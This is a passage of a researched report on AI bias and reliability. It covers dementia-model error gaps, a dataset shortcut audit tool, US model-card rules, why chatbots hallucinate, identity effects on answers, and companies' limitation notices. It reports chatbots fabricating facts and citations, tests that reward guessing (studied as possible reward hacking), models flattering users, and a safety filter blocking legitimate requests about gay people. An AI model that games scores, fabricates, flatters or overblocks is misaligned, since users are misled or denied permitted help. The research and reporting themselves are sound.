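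Most of the models made more errors for people of low status. In the ageing study, a random forest model had a balanced error rate of 36.3% for people from neighbourhoods that were deprived on the state measure and 27.8% for everyone else, so the first rate was 30% higher. The table shows how this relative gap changed when Liu and colleagues added artificial records to balance the training data. A negative figure means that people of low status had the lower error rate.

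| Training data balanced by | Gap on national measure | Gap on state measure | Gap on HOUSES Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.4% | 30.3% | 8.1% |
| National measure | −5.8% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| State measure | −30.4% | 3.9% | −2.0% |
| HOUSES Index | 25.1% | 15.9% | 2.2% |

Balancing by a measure always narrowed the gap on that measure. But balancing by the HOUSES Index tripled the gap on the national measure, from 8.4% to 25.1%. (The article's table gives the second figure as 25.13%, but its text gives 30.37%.) This can happen partly because the measures classify different people as having low status. Of the 652 participants with low status on the HOUSES Index, only 78 also had low status on the national measure.

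The largest swings are probably mostly noise. Only 129 participants had low status on the national measure, and Liu and colleagues set aside 30% of all participants for testing. That leaves about 39 people from this group in the test data, about ten of them with dementia. If the model missed one more of those ten, the gap would rise by about 16 points.

The larger group of residents gives steadier evidence of the same problem. With logistic regression, balancing by the state measure widened the gap on the national measure from 5.6% to 9.3%, and balancing by the national measure widened the gap on the state measure from 4.5% to 6.8%. These changes are small, but they suggest that developers who report a narrower gap should say how they chose the people in each group.

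Oversampling also cannot supply information that the records never contained. Over the five years, residents in the larger group with low status on the national measure averaged 0.71 years without a recorded visit, compared with 0.54 for everyone else. Artificial records based on theirs will tend to have the same gaps. The larger group's labels may also be less reliable than those in the ageing study, where a committee made the diagnoses after detailed assessments. In the larger group, the researchers identified dementia from diagnosis codes, and doctors often fail to detect it. A poor patient with undiagnosed dementia would therefore be labelled healthy, which is the same sort of fault as in the cost algorithm.

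The data included too few Black people for any of these comparisons. Only six participants in the ageing study were Black, as were 203 of the 19,572 other residents, so the results provide almost no evidence about how the models would work for Black patients.

### A tool for finding hidden patterns in medical data

A model can also learn patterns in its data that have nothing to do with medicine, which researchers call shortcuts. Suppose clinics A and B each contribute 1,000 images of skin lesions, taken with different cameras. In clinic A's images, 80% of the lesions are malignant; in clinic B's, 20% are. A model that labels every image from clinic A's camera malignant and every image from clinic B's camera benign will be right 80% of the time. If a third clinic uses the same camera as clinic A, but only 20% of its patients' lesions are malignant, the model will be right 20% of the time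 there.

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called G-AUDIT that checks a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a model on it. The team came from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. For each attribute in the dataset, such as a patient's age or the year of an image, the tool estimates two quantities. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label. Detectability is how well software can work out the attribute from the image, text or table that the model will see. A shortcut needs both. For example, a model can use the camera that took an image as a shortcut only if the camera is recognisable from the image and related to the diagnosis.

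The researchers ran the tool on 25,331 images of skin lesions labelled benign or malignant.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's dimensions were the riskiest attributes, probably because they indicate which clinic or camera an image came from. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions before the audit, but software could still infer the original dimensions. They estimated the possible damage by adding an artificial shortcut of similar strength. In the worst case, the shortcut lowered a model's score by about 0.2, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

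Skin colour had a utility of zero, so it gave no information about whether a lesion in this dataset was malignant. A model trained on the images could still work better on some skin colours than others. A dataset with 20 images of dark skin among 25,000 could also score close to zero, because the tool detects misleading patterns rather than missing patients. It can only check recorded attributes, so it could not check HAM10000 for skin tone.

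In a second test, on 5,201 passages from medical records, the task was to identify language that stigmatises patients. For two of the three kinds of language, the medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model might therefore learn to recognise the specialty instead of the stigmatising language. That could still affect some groups more than others, since all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

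The third dataset contained 34,386 intensive care records, and the task was to predict deaths. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature reading. A missing reading may reflect how a hospital's staff work more than how ill the patient is, and a model that relies on it could fail where staff work differently.

An audit of this kind identifies a pattern that a model could exploit, and the developer then has to test whether the model does. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that the researchers hope developers, healthcare organisations and regulators will use the method. FDA staff were involved, but that does not make its use a condition of FDA approval.

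### What health-record software had to disclose

Hospitals can take precautions against these faults only if they know how a tool was built. In the United States, a rule called HTI-1 required developers of health-record software to provide some of that information. The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal office that certifies such software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

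The requirement took effect in January 2025. It covered predictive tools that developers supplied as part of certified software, such as an alert for sepsis or a score for a patient's risk of returning to hospital. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the 31 items, called source attributes, that developers had to make available. They included:

- who built the tool and who paid for it;
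- its intended use and the patients it was meant for;
- its known risks and limits;
- the data it learned from;
- how the developer tested it and how well it performed;
- plans for maintaining and monitoring it.

According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers also had to describe the tool's output, uses for which it was unsuitable, and whether it used demographic data or information about patients' social circumstances. They had to provide these descriptions in plain language, on the screen or through a link. ONC called the result an AI model card. Developers had to manage the risks of their tools as well.

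An honest card of this kind would have shown hospitals that the care-management score predicted spending, and they could then have asked whether spending was a fair measure of need. A card would have helped less with a classifier trained on HAM10000. The developer could have named the countries the images came from, but not the patients' skin tones, which the dataset doesn't record. The cards, like OpenAI's notice about Whisper, were not addressed to patients.

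### The decision to drop the model cards

ONC has finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes the model-card requirement. The proposed version would have eliminated 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The final version eliminates only 14, but still drops the 31 source attributes and the duty to manage risks. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's auditors, ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026 and it takes effect on 28 December. The old requirement therefore still applied in early December.

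ONC's reasons for removing the cards included a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC argued in the final rule that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) also argues that fewer requirements will give developers more time for what doctors and hospitals need and attract more competitors.

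The health department expects all the changes in the rule to save a total of $1.55 billion, and the model cards account for only part of that. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health-record software, welcomed the rule in general terms and said it was still evaluating the details.

Most people who commented on the model-card proposal opposed it. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read them at the bedside, but argues that their main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety. They could use a card to question a developer before a tool went live, and later to compare the tool's performance with what the developer had promised.

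This seems a good answer to the point about clinicians. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study a tool's training data, but a committee needs to do it only once per version. Clicks during patient care are therefore a poor measure of a card's value. A better measure would be how often a hospital rejected a tool, or restricted its use, because of something on its card.

The FDA had approved more than 1,000 clinical AI applications by January 2025, according to Liu and colleagues, but many of the decision-support tools inside health records fall outside its review of medical devices. This weakens ONC's argument that other regulators are responsible. Nonalgorithmic says the rule against discrimination will be the only federal safeguard left for those tools. To comply with that rule, a hospital will still need much of the information the cards contained.

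Hospitals can still ask for this information. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to request them again whenever a developer updates its model. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have less bargaining power and no staff who can assess the answers.

Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to monitor the tools themselves and record how often staff overrule them. It cites WISeR, a six-state trial in which AI helps Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, decide in advance whether to pay for treatments. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers raised the figure to 84% by approving 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Those figures don't show whether the AI did worse for some groups of patients. A hospital could find out by recording overruled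 decisions by age, sex, race and income, provided that its reviewers did not miss the same errors as the software.

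## Chatbots on rare facts and in less-documented languages

A chatbot may lack training text about particular people, places and events, or in particular languages, and still write about them as fluently as about anything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different, incorrect title.

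The web contains many sentences that give someone's birthday, so a model learns well where a date belongs in such a sentence and how people write dates. But a person's name and job give no clue to the date itself. If the training data never mention that person's birthday, the model spreads its probability over many dates, and the software draws one of them. The answer looks like a date that appeared in a hundred biographies.

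### Estimating what the training data leave out

A chatbot starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then adjust it in further stages, called post-training, to answer questions and follow instructions. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, first considered the base model. They proved that for facts with no pattern to infer, such as birthdays, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

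The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many facts are missing from it, even though a model might remember the ones it saw once. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen most of the species on their list only once can expect to find many more new species than one who has seen each species fifty times. Alan Turing used this idea to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new. It is about equal to the share of observations so far that were of things seen exactly once.

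Suppose a model's training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. About 20% of new statements drawn from the same source would then be about people whose birthdays are not in the data. The model can only guess those birthdays, and a guess is right one time in 365. Even if the model reproduced every birthday in the data correctly, its overall error rate on the new statements would be about 0.20 × 364/365 = 19.9%.

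The full result is a little weaker. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*K* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of once-mentioned facts, *K* is the number of possible wrong answers, *N* is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. With *s* = 0.20, *K* = 364, *N* = 100 million and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18.0%. With only 100,000 examples, the third term would be 0.33, and the bound would be negative and therefore useless. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to the bound. In the first example, at least one such model has an error rate of at most about 20.1%.

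### What the bound assumes

The proof assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, that each fact can be written in only one way, that the training data contain no errors, and that people ask about things as often as the training text mentions them. Different wordings and errors in the data would probably raise the error rate. The last assumption matters more for individual users. Someone who asks only about film stars should see an error rate far below 20%, and someone who researches obscure ancestors should see a higher one.

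Calibration is measured here by δ, the difference between how often a set of statements occurs in the model's own output and how often it occurs in real text. The set contains every statement to which the model gives a probability above a certain cut-off. This is a narrower meaning of calibration than the match between a chatbot's stated confidence and its accuracy. Training tends to make δ small, because if the two shares differed, the model could lower its loss by scaling some probabilities up or down. A badly calibrated model can escape the bound. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors but predicts text very poorly.

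The bound comes from a more general result that compares writing with judging. Imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of randomly chosen false ones, in which the model has to label each as valid or not. It calls a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − *V*/*E* − δ

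where *V* is the number of valid statements. Part of the proof is short. Each false statement makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, but if the model wrongly calls it valid, the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/*E*, which is at least twice as much. The other mistakes are true statements that get too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability has to go to other unlikely statements, and most of those are false.

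This result also covers facts that have a pattern but that the model represents badly. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives text as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. A related model gets it right by spelling the word out before answering, so the remedy was a different method rather than more text. References to books and articles are another exception. Most publications appear many times online, on their authors' pages and in other works' reference lists, so the bound predicts few errors, yet chatbots have been notorious for inventing references.

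Experiments provide some support for the bound. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports controlled simulations in which the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts mentioned only once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the model less well calibrated and, in some cases, halved its false statements. Both results fit the theory, although a simulation with a few thousand examples is very different from a commercial chatbot.

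### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know a birthday. Kalai and colleagues also argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting it doesn't know.

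Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60%. The other guesses on those 40, gets ten right and scores 70%, but it also gives users 30 false answers. A developer who chooses by score would pick the second model.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit but might still score it below a fair answer that contained some made-up information. As an example, they compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

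The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For *t* = 75%, that is 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the later version.) A model that is 60% confident would then average 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points by answering, so it does better to say "I don't know", which scores zero.

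In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safety check. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they didn't, it declined to answer. The results below are for questions that mentioned no penalty. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores.

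| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three models and a third from the fourth. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave it out. When the stated penalty for errors was one point or more, all four models scored better with the check. They also scored better when the instructions set no penalty for errors, but this is weaker evidence for the check because the researchers had replaced it with a procedure that picked the better of the two answers.

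The models also adjusted poorly to high stakes. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The check cannot catch errors that a model repeats every time, and Tan and colleagues found such errors to be common in larger models.

### Objections to the argument about tests

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and staying silent. It concludes that incentives can change the style of what a model writes but not the need to write something. The description of the mechanism is right, but the conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and training can make it more or less likely. The four models in the *Nature* study declined to answer more often when the stated penalty was larger, which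 suggests that their tendency to answer is adjustable.

A better objection is that tests are only one source of the pressure to guess. Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If so, changing how tests are scored would remove only part of the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be. A model that declines appropriately when a question spells out the penalty for a wrong answer may still guess when someone simply asks about their grandmother's village.

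There is also little direct evidence that rewards cause fabrication. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training. The rate of made-up citations was 4.8% in base models and 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three base models.

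This seems to support Kalai and colleagues, but a more specific prediction failed. Naboulsi expected that if models had learned to fabricate because training rewarded it, post-training would increase fabrication most on the questions where the incentive to do so was strongest, and it didn't. Naboulsi's verdict on whether fake citations are a way of gaming the reward is "possibly, but not proven". A model that has learned to follow instructions might also produce citations on request, real or not. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes.

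The rates probably overstate the problem, because the language model that checked the citations online tended to mark real works as fake when its searches worked badly. The models in the study were also small by current standards. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that Stanford University research found the newest models almost never cite works that don't exist, although they flatter users more than earlier models did. If that is right, developers have found ways to reduce at least one kind of fabrication while most well-known tests still rewarded guessing, so such scoring may slow progress without preventing it.

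### What web search and abstention change

A chatbot that searches the web doesn't rely only on its training data. If one page gives a person's birthday, the chatbot can find and copy it, even if the training data rarely mentioned it. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, but point out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers still rewards guessing when the search fails. Search also doesn't help with errors such as miscounting letters.

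Chatbots can also fail to find the right page. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study that found fabrication rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools, which query a database of cases before they answer. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported that several chatbots had given it misinformation about fake images and false claims, before and after the charity published articles about them. A correction on the web helps only if the chatbot finds it and gives it more weight than the pages that repeat the claim.

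For facts that are nowhere online, the only safe answer is "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. It also argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anybody could find. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the first point with a simple system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it would be of little use to most people.

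Models differ widely in how often they answer wrongly instead of declining, according to recent results on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from the company Artificial Analysis. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either answered wrongly or declined. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%, so it answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly and declined only about 6%. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%.

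Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that by November 2026, Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4.2%, among models with at least 45% correct answers. At that rate, it answered at most about 2.3% of all the questions incorrectly. The comparison is rough because the test may have changed between the two results, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. If the model got 45% right, it answered more than half of the questions with some version of "I don't know".

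Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) describes research by Anthropic on the internal workings of one of its models. A mechanism that produced "I don't know" was on by default, and a familiar name switched it off. Sometimes this happened even though the model had not learned the fact in question, and the model then made up an answer. Asking about people and places that appear a few times in the training data may therefore be riskier than asking about ones that never appear.

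### Languages with little text

The same reasoning applies to languages. The speech model Whisper was trained on about 27,000 hours of transcribed English audio for each hour of Icelandic. A shortage of text in a language may hurt a chatbot less than a shortage of recordings hurts a speech model, because a fact the chatbot learned in English can help it answer in Icelandic.

Suppose the height of a mountain appears in 500 English texts and one Icelandic one. A model that connects the two languages well can draw on all of these texts to answer a question in Icelandic, while a model that doesn't is limited to the single Icelandic text. A village councillor's birthday, however, may have appeared once in a local newspaper and nowhere else. Better Icelandic would help the model understand a question about the birthday but would not supply the answer.

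A test translated from English mostly measures how well a model can answer questions in another language about subjects that English speakers write about. A model can score nearly as well in Icelandic as in English on such a test and still do badly on Icelandic schools, laws and local history. To measure that gap in local knowledge, testers need questions that speakers of the language wrote about their own surroundings.

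Translated tests can also exaggerate the gap between languages. For example, a model might get 90% of 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions right in English and 80% in translation. If the translators garbled 60 of the questions so badly that the model could only guess, it would get about 15 of those right. If it did as well on the other 940 as in English, it would get 846 of them right, for a total of about 86%. Roughly four of the ten missing points would then come from the translation and six from the model. Fluent speakers can separate the two by correcting the translation and running the same model again. Any rise in the score shows how much the translation errors lowered it, and any remaining gap is more likely to come from the model. Translation errors matter more as models improve. A model that would get every sound question right in both languages would still lose about 4.5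 points to the garbled ones, and more training text would not recover them.

### Accuracy and the user's stated background

People who write to a chatbot in the same language can also get answers of different quality. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Before each question, they added a line in which the user claimed one of 18 identities, based on traits such as religion, age group or level of education. The identity had no bearing on the right answer, but accuracy differed by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities and was generally lower than when the user mentioned none.

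To find the cause, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the model's internal numbers. Its accuracy was 86% to 87% for every identity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the identity affected which answer the model gave but not its factual knowledge. If so, the problem is not a shortage of facts in the training data, and adding more text about those facts would probably not solve it.

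The 3.8-point difference is the largest among 153 pairs of identities, so chance probably accounts for some of it. A better summary is the mean distance between each identity's accuracy and the average. On TruthfulQA, this was 0.9 points for both Llama and Qwen3 and 1.5 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. On a test of harder general knowledge, it was 0.4 for Llama but 4.5 for gpt-oss. For most of these models, the effect is small compared with the gaps in speech recognition, but users have no way of noticing it.

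Telling the models to ignore the user's identity had mixed results. On the general-knowledge test, it reduced the mean distance for gpt-oss from 4.5 points to 0.6 but made almost no difference to the other two models. On a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, it increased the differences between identities by 32% on average. Removing irrelevant personal details from the question before the model answered it worked better, reducing the differences on TruthfulQA by 77%. Users can do the same by leaving out personal details, except where they matter, as age does in a question about medicine.

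### Whose judgments models reproduce

Many questions, such as whether a comment is offensive, have no single right answer. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (September 2026), Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini examined whose answers models give to such questions. They used 7,210 English texts that 971 people had rated on five-point scales for how intimate a tweet was, how offensive a Reddit comment was or how polite a work email was. They compared these ratings with those of 23 openly available models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters.

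Each model gives a probability to each of the five ratings, and each group of people has its own spread of ratings for the same text. The researchers measured how much probability they would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn the model's spread into the group's. They converted the result into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. A difference of 0.25 between two scores equals moving all the probability one step.

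All the models matched college-educated people best. All the base models matched White people better than Black or Asian people, as did most or all of the post-trained ones (the paper uses both "the majority" and "every"). The average gap between White and Black people was 0.089 for base models, equivalent to moving about 36% of the probability by one step. It was 0.047, or about 19%, for models that had also gone through instruction-tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The models matched men and women about equally well.

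These results suggest that the lean towards White people's judgments comes from the original training text, and that instruction-tuning reduces it. A second experiment provides evidence against instruction-tuning. The researchers told each model to answer as a member of a particular group, and for eleven models they could compare the versions before and after tuning. The untuned versions' answers moved closer to those of every group they were told to represent. The tuned versions' answers moved closer to those of White people and men, but further from those of Black people, Asian people and women.

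The effect was largest for offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 higher than the average person did. Tuned models rated comments 0.080 higher when answering as a Black person, about one and a half times the real difference. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet answering as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as a stereotype that certain groups take more offence than they do.

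Since the two models in a pair share their original training, instruction-tuning is a plausible cause of the difference between them. But the untuned models may understand each group's views less well than their success suggests. They initially rated comments as too offensive, and assigning them an identity tended to lower their ratings, which brought them closer to almost everyone's. Any instruction that lowered their ratings might have had a similar effect. The human data are also limited to about six ratings per text, so a group's spread of opinion on one comment may come from one or two people. The researchers repeated the comparison with matched numbers of raters and found the same order for the tuned models, though with smaller gaps.

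Tuning could plausibly introduce a viewpoint, because developers pay people to write or rank answers and the model learns to produce what those people prefer. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Santurkar and co-authors, which found that the opinions of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were closer to those of the demographic groups the raters came from. Hiring a more varied group of raters might therefore help, but it would not be enough if they all had to follow the same narrow instructions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the raters' managers or the client who ordered the work often choose which values to favour.

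## What AI companies tell users about limitations

Chatbot users cannot inspect the training data or find out who rated the chatbot's answers. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot all warn that their chatbots make mistakes, but they rarely tell users how often, or which users are likely to encounter the most.

### The warning on the screen

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the opening screen listed three limitations: the chatbot might occasionally give incorrect information, might occasionally produce harmful instructions or biased content, and had limited knowledge of events after 2021. A research guide from Dartmouth mentions a pop-up that encouraged first-time users to "check your facts". In 2023 OpenAI added a warning under the chat box about inaccurate information on people, places or facts. It later replaced this with a more general warning: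 "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

Unlike the 2022 list, the later line stays in view during the conversation and tells users what to do. But it no longer mentions bias, and it doesn't indicate whether a quotation is riskier than a recipe, or a question in Icelandic riskier than the same question in English.

The warning will probably stay for a long time. New Kerala quotes Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, as saying the company will advise users to double-check answers until the product is provably more reliable than a human expert in every domain. By that standard, weakness in one subject is enough to keep the warning on every answer, even in subjects where the model rarely fails.

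In 2025, Google and Anthropic used similar wording under the chat boxes of Gemini and Claude, telling users that the chatbot could make mistakes and that they should double-check its responses. Microsoft (2026) writes in its transparency note for Copilot, dated 10 November, that it reminds users through the interface that Copilot can make mistakes. In a separate notice to IT administrators, Microsoft (2025) describes a setting that lets employers bold the disclaimer in Copilot Chat and add a link to their own AI policy. A hospital, for example, could use that link to tell staff which tasks they should not give to Copilot.

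Some critics want blunter language. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison argued in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them, not debate linguistics* that new users urgently need to know they can't trust such tools for facts, even if "lie" wrongly implies intent. That was a fair description of chatbots at the time, but it would be too sweeping for the best current models, whose errors are rarer and therefore harder to anticipate.

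### Help pages

OpenAI's *Is ChatGPT biased?* is short but fairly specific. It says that the model is skewed towards Western views and performs best in English, that it may reinforce a user's opinions by agreeing with them, and that it may unfairly judge students who are learning English as a second language. OpenAI also admits that it has tested some of its steps against harmful content only in English. A teacher can act on this, for instance by not letting ChatGPT mark English learners' essays unsupervised. However, the page does not indicate how large any of these effects are, and it does not mention training data. In *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), which is about how answers vary with a user's name and is written for a more specialised audience, OpenAI acknowledges that language models can absorb social biases from their training data.

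A second page, OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, covers accuracy. It attributes answers to patterns in the training data and lists typical errors, such as wrong dates and invented quotations or studies. OpenAI also warns that "Confidence isn't reliability", which is good advice because models tend to be overconfident on hard questions. It recommends treating an answer as a first draft and opening the links that ChatGPT cites. Both pages show only a relative date, such as "Updated: 2 days ago", so a reader who saves a copy can't later tell which version it is.

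Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* explains the causes best. To illustrate random sampling, Google says the model may complete "peanut butter and" with "banana" instead of the more likely "jelly", and warns that answers to the same prompt can vary. Google adds that language models are "neither information databases nor deterministic information retrieval systems". It also says Gemini can make errors when it searches the web, by choosing a poor query, misinterpreting the results or using them badly in its answer.

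In the overview, Google also writes that gaps and biases in the training data can affect Gemini's answers, and that some topics have "data voids", where there is too little reliable information for a model to learn from. But a user with a question about Welsh local history can't tell from the page whether that topic is one of them. The page also doesn't advise users to check Gemini's answers. Google last updated it on 25 July 2024, and it still contains promises of features that were new that summer.

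In a shorter page, *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?*, Anthropic warns of out-of-date information and of quotations that look authoritative but have no basis in fact. It tells users to scrutinise high-stakes advice, check the sources Claude cites, and not rely on Claude alone. The page doesn't mention languages or groups of people, so users who write in Swahili get the same advice as those who write in English, although the Swahili writers may need it more.

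### What Microsoft writes about Copilot

Microsoft's transparency note is much longer and has the most examples. If a user asks Copilot to translate "He is a nurse" and "She is a doctor" into Turkish, which has no grammatical gender, and then back into English, the result may be "She is a nurse" and "He is a doctor". A request for a picture of "fatherless children" might produce children of only one race. Microsoft attributes such results to biases in its models' training data. The note also describes a cause outside the training data. If a safety filter treats the word "gay" as a sign of harmful content, Copilot may block legitimate requests about gay people.

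Microsoft also warns in the note that Copilot worked best in English at release and that a speaker's accent may affect voice input, but it gives no error rates for either. Microsoft explains that two users may disagree about how useful the same answer is, so it broadly defines performance as the application working "as users expect". That definition makes sense for a poem or a holiday plan, but much less for speech recognition, where a word is usually either right or wrong and researchers have measured large gaps between accents in other systems. Microsoft also writes that it re-runs its evaluations whenever the product changes, so it must have some figures on safety and performance that it could publish.

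The terms of use are far less informative. In the version that took effect on 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and told people not to rely on it for important advice. This is hard to reconcile with the transparency note, which presents Copilot as a tool for research, office documents and email. Most users will probably believe whichever description matches how the product looks. According to ITPro, Microsoft has since confirmed that the wording needs updating.

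Business customers get separate documents. In February 2026, Microsoft replaced the transparency note for Microsoft 365 Copilot with an "application card". The card is meant to help organisations understand the product, and they can share it with the people the product affects. On its page for cloud customers, Google warns that Gemini models may be overconfident and may invent links to web pages that have never existed. It also points out that inaccurate or biased prompts can make the output worse, which may lead customers to blame their own prompts for errors that came from the model.

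### Model cards and datasheets

Longer documents of this kind go back to two proposals by AI researchers. In 2018 Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, and several colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets. They took the idea from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves and what it is for. A dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses they would advise against. The creators of HAM10000, a skin-lesion collection, would have had to disclose that nobody recorded the patients' skin tones.

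Margaret Mitchell and co-authors, including Gebru, proposed model cards in 2019. The most important part of a card is the test results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, such as older women. If the companies studied in *Gender Shades* had published such cards, their customers could have seen the errors on darker-skinned women without waiting for outside researchers to find them.

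Many developers publish what they call model cards, but these don't always report results for each group. In its card for the speech model Whisper, for instance, OpenAI warns that accuracy varies across accents but doesn't give error rates for them. The largest companies now publish system cards for their chatbots, which can run to more than a hundred pages, with much of that space given to dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks. They also contain some of the figures that help pages lack. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported scores on a knowledge test translated into 13 languages and results from tests of hallucination and social bias. It described the training data only in broad categories, such as publicly available text and material from partners.

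### The notices compared

The table compares these documents on five points that matter to a user.

| Notice | Groups, languages or topics at risk | Figures | Causes | Advice | On screen during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's line under the chat box | None | None | None | Check important information | Yes |
| ChatGPT bias page | Non-Western views, other languages, English learners | None | Agreement with users, some safety tests only in English | Review content carefully | No |
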